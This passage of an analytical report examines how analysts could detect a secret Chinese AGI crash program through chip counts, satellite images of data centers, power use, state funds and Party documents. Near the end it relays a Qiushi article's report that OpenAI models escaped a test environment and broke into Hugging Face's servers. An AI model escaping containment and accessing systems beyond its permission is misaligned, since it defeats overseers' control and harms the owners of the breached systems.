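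A state content to follow the leading labs could manage with much less computing power. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 29,000 chips would take about 3,600 two years later. The follower could also skip many of the failed experiments or train on the outputs of American models. Chip counts are therefore a reasonable indicator of an attempt to overtake the leading labs, but a poor one for a small program trying to catch up.

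Better disclosure would help somewhat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their computing power among uses. A secret program would not publish such figures, but if several other labs did, analysts could estimate how many chips a serious program needs beyond those used for training runs.

### Scattered clusters and stockpiles

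A state might also combine computing power without moving any chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building constantly exchange updates to the model. *Distributed training* spreads the work over several sites. Slow links between cities used to make this impractical, but developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for a while before sharing its results. A 29,000-chip run split across ten sites needs only about 2,900 chips at each, and none of the sites would look unusual.

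China has been building networks that could help it combine computing power from many data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes one that opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities and reportedly works at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and the claim doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model across such a network. As with the East Data, West Computing centers, the warning sign is chips reserved for one customer, here at many sites during the same months.

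Chinese labs already do much of their training abroad, according to Asia Society, so an analyst who counted only chips on Chinese soil could miss a large part of what the labs use. ChinaTalk, by contrast, says that chips rented abroad are unsuitable for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between countries. This seems doubtful, because if all the chips for a run are in one Malaysian data center, they exchange updates with each other and not with China.

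Stockpiling can cause a false alarm. Companies that expect new export controls buy early, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia H20 chips by the time Washington restricted them in April 2025. Huawei stockpiled large amounts of foreign chip wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025. An analyst who saw only the orders might have suspected a crash program, but the buyers were mostly worried about losing their suppliers.

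How quickly chips are put to use after delivery can help distinguish a company hedging against a ban from a crash program. The company may store some of its chips or install them slowly as customers appear. The managers of a crash program would want every chip running as soon as it arrived, even if they had no customers.

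## Power plants, grid data and satellite images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI site needs a lot of cooling equipment as well as heavy power lines. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst who has lost track of a shipment of chips may therefore still be able to find the building they went to and estimate how many chips it holds.

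### From cleared land to spinning fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure data centers from outside. They usually start with a tip, such as a news story or a company announcement. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A secret program's managers would try to prevent such tips, so analysts would have to search a much larger area.

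Land clearance is the earliest sign a satellite can see. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show small equipment but frequent enough to show roughly when land was cleared and roofs went up. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, builders began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. An analyst who noticed the clearing would have had about 20 months' warning. The cleared area also gives a rough idea of how large the site could become, but at that stage it could just as well be meant for warehouses.

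Transmission lines lead to a substation, which lowers the voltage so the site can use the electricity. The substation's capacity limits how much power the site can draw from the grid. American substations usually stand in the open, but Chinese builders often put them inside a plain rectangular building, so an analyst sees only the cables coming out. Some sites can open before their grid connection is ready because they also have their own gas turbines.

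Backup generators stand in rows beside the building. In the United States, owners need an air-quality permit for the diesel exhaust, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough to run the whole site, so the total capacity is a fair guide to the site's size, although some of the largest AI sites have much less backup capacity.

Cooling equipment is the best evidence that a building holds AI chips. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average and so need more cooling.

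Analysts look for heat and movement to tell whether a site is running. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the picture. Epoch AI's researchers saw these at Horinger, along with cars parked outside one building and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. At some sites they also use thermal images from drones, but a foreign government can keep drones out of its airspace.

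Official documents fill some of the gaps. In September 2026 a local government announced a "completion acceptance filing" for another Horinger building, which helped Epoch AI estimate that the building would start running in December. C4ADS found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents about data center projects in Xinjiang. Tenders and similar records can reveal equipment inside a building that a photograph of the roof can't show, but the managers of a secret program would keep such records off public websites.

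Analysts can't tell from any of these signs what the chips are doing. The same building can train a new model one month and run chatbots for customers the next, with the same rooftop fans running. Analysts may not know who is using the chips either, because cloud companies and AI labs often keep their rental deals secret.

### Converting megawatts into chips

Nvidia rates its standard eight-H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW), and the 29,000-chip training run from the previous section needs about 38 MW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI, so the site for that run would need about 46 to 57 MW in total.

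Analysts usually have to work in the other direction, from what they can see on the roof. Epoch AI measures the cooling units, counts their fans and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

power for computers = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit for the building.

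Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks its model's estimate of the power supply for a site's computers will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 38 MW would usually mean something between 27 and 53 MW. Product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. The model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison, but the researchers had already used those comparisons to tune the model, so it may do worse on new sites. It can also fail badly if researchers misidentify the equipment. For one Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (GW, or 1,500 MW) because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

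The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. That makes it harder for other groups to check the results.

The cooling model gave 286 MW for four buildings at Horinger. Epoch AI reduced this to about 216 MW because only about 76 percent of the server racks in the area were reportedly in use, and then to 170 MW because one building hadn't opened. To estimate the number of chips from the power figure, Epoch AI had to guess which chips Huawei had installed. It assumed each building used whatever Huawei was selling four months before the building opened, which gave about 113,000 chips, equivalent to the 81,000 H100s given earlier.

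The 90 percent range is very wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the low end exceeds what the 29,000-chip run needs, so better pictures of Horinger would do little to settle whether Huawei *could* train a large model there.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the database's 96 sites are in the United States. Epoch's researchers had searched China's major data center hubs and studied several of the largest candidates in depth. They found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger: the data center company VNET's site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's site in Wuhu. Searching known hubs is a good way to find large commercial sites, but it would be much less likely to find a site deliberately built elsewhere.

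### What satellites miss

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The paper rounds to one kilowatt per chip, so 10 MW corresponds to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. By this estimate, analysts should be able to spot a 38 MW site if nobody hides it.

Whether satellite images can reveal a small data center depends mainly on its cooling. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter container and needs no outdoor equipment that would attract attention.

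The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it comes from a single test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test does not show whether the classifier can recognize sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one somewhere in China.

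Small training runs could fall within this untested range. The 2,900-chip run from the previous section would need only about 3.8 MW, as would each of ten sites sharing the 29,000-chip run.

Electricity records could help identify data centers, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses and some factories also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A foreign analyst would also need records from the rival's power companies, which are unlikely to share them.

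Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They also try to use sales records to set an upper limit on hidden chips. They think roughly a million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide might remain untraceable, which is too high a limit to offer much reassurance.

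*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training can split one training run across many sites. The paper is about agreements under which inspectors could visit data centers and count the chips. Tracking chips may well be the better method when both governments cooperate, but an analyst watching for a secret program has no right to inspect anything and has to rely on satellites and incomplete sales records.

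### Shrinking power needs

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a fixed amount of computing needs less power every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power in a single data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity about every seven. Power at the largest site has thus grown about 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so the power needed per unit of computing has fallen by about 30 percent a year.

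If that continued, the 38 MW run would need about 27 MW after one year, 19 MW after two and 9 MW after four. If better training methods also halved the computing needed every eight months, as in the research Egan cites, a lab could get the same result two years from now with little more than 2 MW, well below what Clymer's classifier could find.

Chinese sites are currently easier to see because Huawei's chips use more power for the same amount of computing. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world by computing capacity. The 29,000-chip run would take about 61 MW with Horinger's equipment and 25 MW with Colossus 2's. American export controls therefore make the program easier for American analysts to detect, as long as it can't get enough smuggled chips.

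A program trying to overtake the leading American labs would be much harder to hide. Nesov's guess for a 2027 model implies 430,000 H100s, which would draw about 560 MW. Epoch AI knows of only four AI data centers in the world with more power.

### China's power boom and empty buildings

A new power plant beside a Chinese data center is weak evidence of urgency, because China is building power plants very quickly for its factories and cities as well as for AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. At that pace it would add 38 MW roughly every 67 minutes. Two-thirds of the planned growth is renewable, and wind and solar plants seldom run at full capacity, but the increase still far exceeds what one training run needs.

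National electricity statistics would not reveal a 38 MW site either. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1,200 GW, and the site would use about 0.003 percent of that. It could also connect to the existing grid, so the lack of a dedicated power plant is little evidence that no program exists.

The East Data, West Computing project also puts data centers in western regions with plentiful renewable energy and, as Hanso notes, cooler weather. An analyst should expect new power lines and data centers to go up together there, with or without an AGI program.

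In the United States, grid power is harder to get quickly. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years. A dedicated power supply there is better evidence that a developer is in a hurry, but the developer is usually a company. The data center that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas turbines, and a Chinese analyst who took them as a sign of a government crash program would be raising a false alarm. In either country, stronger evidence of a crash program would be officials cutting power to factories or other data centers to supply one AI site.

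Analysts who assume that every data center is full of chips can overestimate a rival's computing power. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, notes that many of China's AI data centers were reportedly unused. An empty building can have a large substation, rows of generators and a roof full of cooling towers, because local officials or investors expected customers who never came. American analysts in the 1950s similarly overestimated Soviet bomber production, partly by reasoning from the size of factories.

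Analysts could also miss a program that uses empty buildings. If a state moved chips into a data center that had stood idle for two years, there would be no land clearance or construction to see, and analysts would not get the 20 months of notice available at Horinger. The only visible change might be that the fans had started to turn. Analysts should therefore keep checking finished buildings, even though new construction is easier to notice.

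### The military complex near Beijing

China's military is building a complex on about 1,500 acres some 30 km southwest of Beijing, according to AsiaNews (2025), which summarized a Financial Times report. The site will be at least ten times the size of the Pentagon, and US intelligence expects it to serve as a wartime command center. Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, has suggested it could also shelter an AGI data center.

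Webster mentioned the idea briefly in his August 2025 article, then developed it in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a post for the China-Russia Report newsletter, which he edits. He argues that a command center would explain heavy security and give the government a plausible cover story. Some of the construction appears to be underground, where satellites can't see it. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also thinks a state would want one huge campus, because chips at separate sites lose time exchanging data, and he contrasts the site's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for a data center that Meta is planning in Louisiana.

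Webster admits in the same post that his "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex. He adds that the Party would try to conceal any evidence of a covert program.

An analyst would also expect to see almost everything he lists at a command center, since headquarters built for wartime have guards, bunkers and plenty of land. In Pherson Associates' grid, these signs would rate "highly likely" in both columns, so they barely change the odds. The comparison with Meta is also misleading, because 92 acres is the floor space of Meta's planned buildings (about 4 million square feet), while the land around them covers about 2,250 acres. Developments in distributed training also weaken his argument that a state would need a single campus.

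Webster is right that a lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a hidden data center. But if analysts attribute every missing sign to concealment, no evidence could ever count against the idea. Building underground hides the chips but doesn't reduce the electricity they need or the heat they produce. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would still draw about 130 MW, and nearly all of that power would become heat that has to go into the air, the ground or the lake.

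Specialists could test the suggestion by looking for a power connection far too large for a headquarters, or for part of the lake that stays free of ice in midwinter. Finding a modest amount of equipment would prove little, because a command center has its own computers and generators. If a careful search found no sign of a load above 100 MW, a large AI cluster at the complex would be less likely, though a small one could still be there.

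## State funds and budgets

Even a program hidden from satellites has to pay for its chips, buildings and staff, so analysts can look for signs of it in government budgets, company registries and the accounts of state investment funds. These records can show that AI is a priority, if spending on it grows while other items shrink, and that the effort is concentrated, if one lab receives most of the money. They can also show haste, for example if officials release large sums outside the yearly budget or pay far above market price to get equipment sooner. Like satellite images, financial records seldom show what the chips are for.

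### From announcement to payment

Much of China's state money for technology companies passes through *government guidance funds*, which buy shares in companies in industries that officials want to promote. A fund's *target* is the amount officials hope it will raise. Its *committed capital* is what investors have formally promised, and its *paid-in capital* is what they have handed over. The fund spends the money later still, and headlines often give only the target.

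The central government put 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) into the national venture capital guidance fund, launched on 26 December 2025, and hopes to mobilize 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* explains that the national fund invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, usually run by private firms, that buy shares in companies. The managers look for partners along the way. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) lists local governments, central state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors. The 1 trillion yuan target includes the money officials hope these partners will contribute.

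China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put each regional fund at more than 50 billion yuan. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) reported lower figures from the company registry, with registered capital of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan. Even that total of about 122 billion yuan is pledged money rather than cash. Nationwide, Wang counts 2,023 guidance funds with 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments at the end of 2024, or 62 percent of their combined target.

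### The main funds and their real size

| Source of money | Date | Amount (yuan) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | Young companies, from computing power to robots |
| Central state firms' fund | October 2025 | 51 billion | "Strategic emerging industries" |
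| National venture guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion, with a target of 1 trillion | Young companies in chips, biotechnology, AI and other fields |
| Central science budget | 2026 | 426 billion for the year | All science and technology |

Adding up the largest figure in each row gives a badly misleading total of about 1.9 trillion yuan, or some $270 billion, which is more than the $200 billion crash program in RAND's exercise. The total counts the AI fund's 60 billion yuan twice, because all of it came from the Big Fund's third phase, according to Zhang (2025). That phase's backers include the Ministry of Finance and six large state banks. The total also treats the venture fund's target as money already raised, and it mixes one year's science budget with funds meant to last much longer. Guidance funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years, Wang writes, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)*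 (2025) reports that the state firms' fund has five years to invest.

Subtracting the double counting, the venture fund's target and the general science budget leaves about 495 billion yuan. If the managers spent all of it over five years, which would be fast, that would be 99 billion yuan a year, or about $14 billion. Only part of that would reach AI labs, because the Big Fund buys stakes in chip companies and the venture fund also pays for quantum technology and drugs.

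This estimate leaves out local support, which is hard to total. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Some cities also issue compute vouchers, which smaller companies can use to rent computing power. Vouchers are mild evidence against a crash program, since they spread scarce chips among many users.

Private companies spend much more than the state funds. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025 and would spend about the same in 2026. That estimate leaves out ByteDance. Bank of America put Chinese AI investment in 2025 as high as $98 billion. By March, the US companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. By October, their capital spending plans had risen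 to as much as $740 billion. The Chinese funds' $14 billion a year would be about 2 percent of that.

### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. In 1944, its most expensive year, it took roughly 0.4 percent of American economic output and 1 percent of federal spending. Budget figures in BOFIT's *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026) imply that China's output in 2025 was about 140 trillion yuan. Spending 0.4 percent of that would come to 560 billion yuan, or about $81 billion, a year, which is more than the central government's whole science budget. RAND's figure of $200 billion in 12 months would be about 1 percent of China's output.

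The size of spending alone is a poor test for a state crash program. Four American companies plan to spend more than 2 percent of American output in 2026, over five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4 percent, but their shareholders and lenders are providing the money. A Chinese analyst who used that 0.4 percent share as a threshold would wrongly conclude that Washington is running a crash program.

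A crash program for AGI could also take a smaller share of the economy than the atomic bomb did. Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $40 billion a year. That is roughly half of what China would spend if it devoted the same share of its economy to AGI as the United States devoted to the Manhattan Project. China might have to pay more for the same result, because its own chips are less efficient and smuggled ones are expensive.

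### What the Chinese accounts show

A large crash program might appear in the budget as a new item or as a gap that officials can't explain. China's Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) gives separate figures for only a few kinds of central spending, such as diplomacy, defense, education and science, but not for AI. The central government planned to raise science spending by 10 percent in 2026, which MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, takes as a sign that science has become a higher priority. But the increase is only 39 billion yuan, which would pay for about 7 percent of a program the size of the Manhattan Project if all of it went to AGI. The government also spent 2.6 percent less on science in 2025 than it had budgeted, which would be unusual during a crash program.

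Gaps between budgeted and actual spending are common even in ordinary years. In 2025 central spending on stockpiles of grain, edible oil and other materials was 22 percent, or about 29 billion yuan, under budget. The ministry said it had mainly taken back surplus funds, though an analyst looking for diverted money might have been suspicious. An unexplained gap that recurred every year would be more worrying.

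Money taken from other priorities would be better evidence of a crash program, because ministries and provinces resist cuts and a government seldom imposes them just to promote an industry. No such shift is visible. According to MERICS, spending on social security rose 8.6 percent in the first two months of 2026, slightly faster than spending on science. Zhao (2026) reports a 7 percent rise in the defense budget. A very large new program would also be hard to pay for quietly because China's finances are tight. Interest on debt already takes almost a fifth of the central government's own spending, so the leadership would have to cut something or borrow more.

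The money is also spread across many recipients. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xi told financial firms in July 2026 to "invest early, invest small". The managers of a crash program would want to make a few very large payments instead. The venture fund's regional funds have made more than 25 investments in several industries. The closest the state has come to concentrating its money is DeepSeek's October round, in which state investors supplied roughly 28 billion yuan. That is a lot for one lab, but it is about 5 percent of what China would spend in a year if it devoted the same share of its economy to AGI as the United States did to the Manhattan Project.

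A state that wanted AGI at any price might also stop requiring companies to return its money. Most Chinese investors, including those handling state money, still require this. Wang found that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which makes the company buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a goal such as a stock market listing. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. Local officials add their own demands, often that a company invest in their area, and they want results before they move to their next post in three to five years. These terms push companies toward products they can sell soon.

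DeepSeek is an exception. Its managers told investors that research would come before short-term profit, according to Fortune (2026). But Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested on worse terms than the state, so patience about profits doesn't distinguish a state program from a private bet on AGI. A state fund that gave one lab tens of billions of yuan with no claim on profits and no buyback clause would be much more unusual.

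The public accounts therefore still support the judgment in The Wire China that there is no sign of a Manhattan-scale investment in AGI.

### Alarming headlines about state money

DeepSeek's first funding round shows how a false alarm can start. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, May 2026) named the Big Fund as lead investor and reported that the check had come from the Chinese government. But in the final deal, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan, nearly half the total, according to the South China Morning Post. Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* put the national AI fund's investment at about 1 billion yuan. Registry records in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) showed that fund holding about 0.28 percent of the company.

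The early reports were partly right, since the AI fund's money came from the Big Fund. But an analyst who treated them as fact would have recorded a state-led financing of China's best-known lab two months before the registry showed a tiny stake. An analyst could also underestimate the stake, since the state fund got better terms than its small payment would suggest, although 0.28 percent of the votes gives it little influence over decisions.

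State investment has also become so common that analysts can infer little from it about any one company. Chen reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital that one data company tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Their share rose partly because other investors left. According to Wang, funds raised in dollars fell from nearly 14 percent of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1 percent by early 2025, as American restrictions approached and Beijing cracked down on its own technology companies. A Chinese AI company looking for investors will usually end up with some from the state, whether or not there is a crash program.

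Trends can mislead for the same reason. Lazarus cites figures from PitchBook, a financial data company, showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. That increase can look like a mobilization when the size of the market is left out. The state was taking a larger part in a smaller market, as the total value of Chinese AI deals has been only $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half its 2021 peak of $23.3 billion.

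### Spending outside the published budget

Published accounts are much less useful for ruling out a program. As CSIS notes, China's budget report gives no detailed national breakdown of spending by category. Local governments account for 85 percent of spending in the main public budget, so the central figures show only a small part of it. State-owned companies can also pay for data centers from their own revenue, without the money passing through a ministry.

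Beijing could hide even a very large program in its bond spending. In 2026 it set aside 800 billion yuan from *ultra-long special treasury bonds* for "major national strategies and security capacity-building in key areas". The same amount paid for more than 1,400 projects in 2025. An AGI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would fit under that heading, but it would take 70 percent of the money, and many other projects would lose their funding. MERICS notes that the government leaves these bonds out of its headline deficit. The bonds can also fund technology investment. The Edge Singapore reports that Beijing used them to finance its 100 billion yuan for the venture fund.

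The state could also hide the program in its military budget, which was 1.91 trillion yuan in 2026. A program costing 560 billion yuan would take 29 percent of that, enough to reduce spending on pay and weapons. A smaller program would be easy to hide. If chips, servers and buildings cost $50,000 per H100, the 29,000-chip cluster described earlier would cost about $1.5 billion, or 10 billion yuan. That is half a percent of the military budget and about 8 percent of its increase in 2026.

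Democracies can also hide such spending. Congress approved most of the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for, and the US government still publishes little more than totals for its intelligence budget.

If only three in ten crash programs would leave a recognizable mark in the state's published accounts, and nothing else would leave such a mark, finding none would lower the probability that a program exists from 5 percent to 3.6 percent. Analysts may learn more from the accounts of companies that sell to the program. A publicly traded maker of servers or cooling equipment has to report its revenue. If it suddenly gained a large customer that it wouldn't name, that would be worth investigating, though the customer could be an ordinary military project or a buyer of smuggled chips.

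## What leaders and party documents say about AGI

Financial accounts can show what a government buys but seldom what it hopes to achieve, so analysts also read speeches, plans and party journals. Chinese officials and scholars write a great deal about AI, and publishing a text is far cheaper than buying chips, so analysts need ways to decide which texts to take seriously.

### How analysts read official texts

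Analysts first look at the author's rank. The Party does some of this ranking itself by listing texts its members must study. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) gave its staff and students twelve required texts in May 2025, including Xi Jinping's remarks on AI to the Politburo, and listed an article on AI by the scientist Gao Wen as optional.

A signed article by a serving minister carries less weight than Xi's own words but much more than a scholar's essay. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote one about threats to China for *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to Trivium China (2026), he cited the war in Iran as evidence of AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare. A story's placement also matters. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, notes which page of the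 Party's main newspaper each important story appears on.

Analysts also record when a phrase first appears, because new wording may mark a new policy. Publication can lag well behind the decision. Xi delivered the speech *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) to the Politburo on 30 January (Qiushi, 2026), but the journal Qiushi did not print it until 1 June. An analyst who relied on the journal would have been four months late.

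Different versions of one text can show what editors wanted each audience to believe. In January 2026, People's Daily (2026) published a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said he would rather slow down a little than rush toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A month later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gave foreign readers English excerpts, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. Zeng's warning was therefore not just for foreigners, but the note makes it hard to treat the warning as official policy.

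Analysts also try to separate instructions to officials from attempts to persuade the public. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI, in Johnson's translation. In July 2026 he told foreign guests that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to Xinhua. The remark to the Politburo is probably the better guide to policy, but outsiders have only an official summary of that session, which propaganda officials could have edited before its release.

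Propaganda aimed at the public can still reveal a secret. In 1943 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and other German leaders promised their people that new weapons would avenge the British bombing of German cities. Alexander George's *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) describes how British analysts concluded that the weapons were real. They reasoned that Goebbels would not risk damaging morale by raising false hopes at home. They also inferred delays from changes in the promises. Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at England in June 1944.

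The inference worked because a false promise would have hurt Goebbels. Most official Chinese statements about AI carry little such risk, because it is hard to show that a leader who promised to "attach importance" to a technology has failed to do so.

### One Chinese term for two ideas

The first word of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) means "general-purpose" or "in common use", so the term can refer either to AGI or to AI with many uses.

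Analysts can often infer a term's meaning from what the author contrasts it with. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for coordinated planning of "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here "general" plainly means not limited to one industry, but Johnson treats the passage as evidence that AGI had entered industrial strategy.

Other authors clearly mean AGI. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, describes a common view that AI advances from narrow AI to general intelligence and then to superintelligence. In the People's Daily conversation, the newspaper's commentator also treated general AI and superintelligence as separate subjects, and said people discuss general AI enthusiastically.

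A single document can use the term in both senses. Beijing's city government put "general artificial intelligence" in the title of its May 2023 measures, most of which deal with computing power, training data and large language models. One of them calls for "exploring new paths" toward general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. That sounds much more like AGI, because developers can already build chatbots with existing methods. An analyst who counted every use of the term would mix the two meanings.

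### The record from 2017 to early 2026

The State Council's 2017 AI plan has high authority, but it mentions general AI only in a technical passage. The phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" comes at the end of a list of research topics, after items such as natural language understanding and decision-making with incomplete information. Johnson cites this phrase as evidence of an early AGI goal, but later in the same article he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name. These statements contradict each other, which matters because his argument relies on when the term first appeared.

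The Politburo took up the term on 28 April 2023, when it told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. In the official summary of the meeting, which was about the economy, this sentence comes just after one about electric cars and charging stations. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six weeks earlier, so the Politburo may have meant only that China needed large models of its own. The wording is still significant because it came from the Politburo, but it set no deadline or budget.

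The official title of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI included the goals of self-reliance and an "application orientation". Johnson describes the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI, partly because Xi asked for advances in basic theory and in software and hardware that China controls. But a government that wanted reliable AI for its factories would also ask for these advances.

The State Council's AI+ plan followed in August 2025. Chan points out that it never refers directly to AGI, though the Politburo had used the Chinese term more than two years earlier. The plan sets out uses of AI in science, industry, consumption and public administration.

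The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, according to VandeHei. The count is good evidence that AI has become a higher priority, but it includes mentions of every kind of AI. The plan also has a whole chapter on computing power. In a passage that Yang Jianlei quotes in a Party journal, the plan calls for using China's data, industries and many possible applications to deeply change production.

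Attention to AGI in these documents has not risen steadily. The term appeared in a research list in 2017 and in a Politburo summary in 2023, and then central documents put more weight on applications. Johnson attributes this shift to AGI having become part of general planning. It seems more likely that officials had found a clearer name, "AI+", for what they wanted most. Qiushi's website still emphasized applications in November 2026, arguing that AI's economic value will depend less and less on how fast the technology improves and more on how far companies use it to raise productivity.

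### Autumn 2026 and the "intelligence explosion"

Official Chinese statements in autumn 2026 conflicted on how dangerous AI might become. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says that in September China dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". That same month, Chen Yixin warned that the use of AI in "cognitive warfare" against China threatened the country's political system.

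On 16 November *Qiushi* published a much starker warning. According to jacquesthibs, the article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article is probably Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (《如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战》), which matches that description in date and subject.

Some Chinese readers think "explosion" is too strong a translation. The article used *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which can also mean a "burst" of intelligence, while the usual technical term is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸). An automated search using CSET's keyword list would have missed this article even if the list had been corrected to use the standard term.

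Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. By November the warning had also moved from *Qiushi*'s website to the more prominent printed journal. In the website article, published in July, Zhong Yan wrote that AI might threaten human survival once general AI arrived, but attributed this view to Elon Musk. The same article reported that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

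Other readers take the article as the journal's own view, and there is good evidence on their side:

- Xi's article in the same issue was about the Asia-Pacific, People's Daily reports, so the most authoritative text in the issue was on another subject.
- The issue also included an essay by the writer Zhou Guoping, who argues that AI is a machine and not a new species, and sees no clear sign that it will become conscious.
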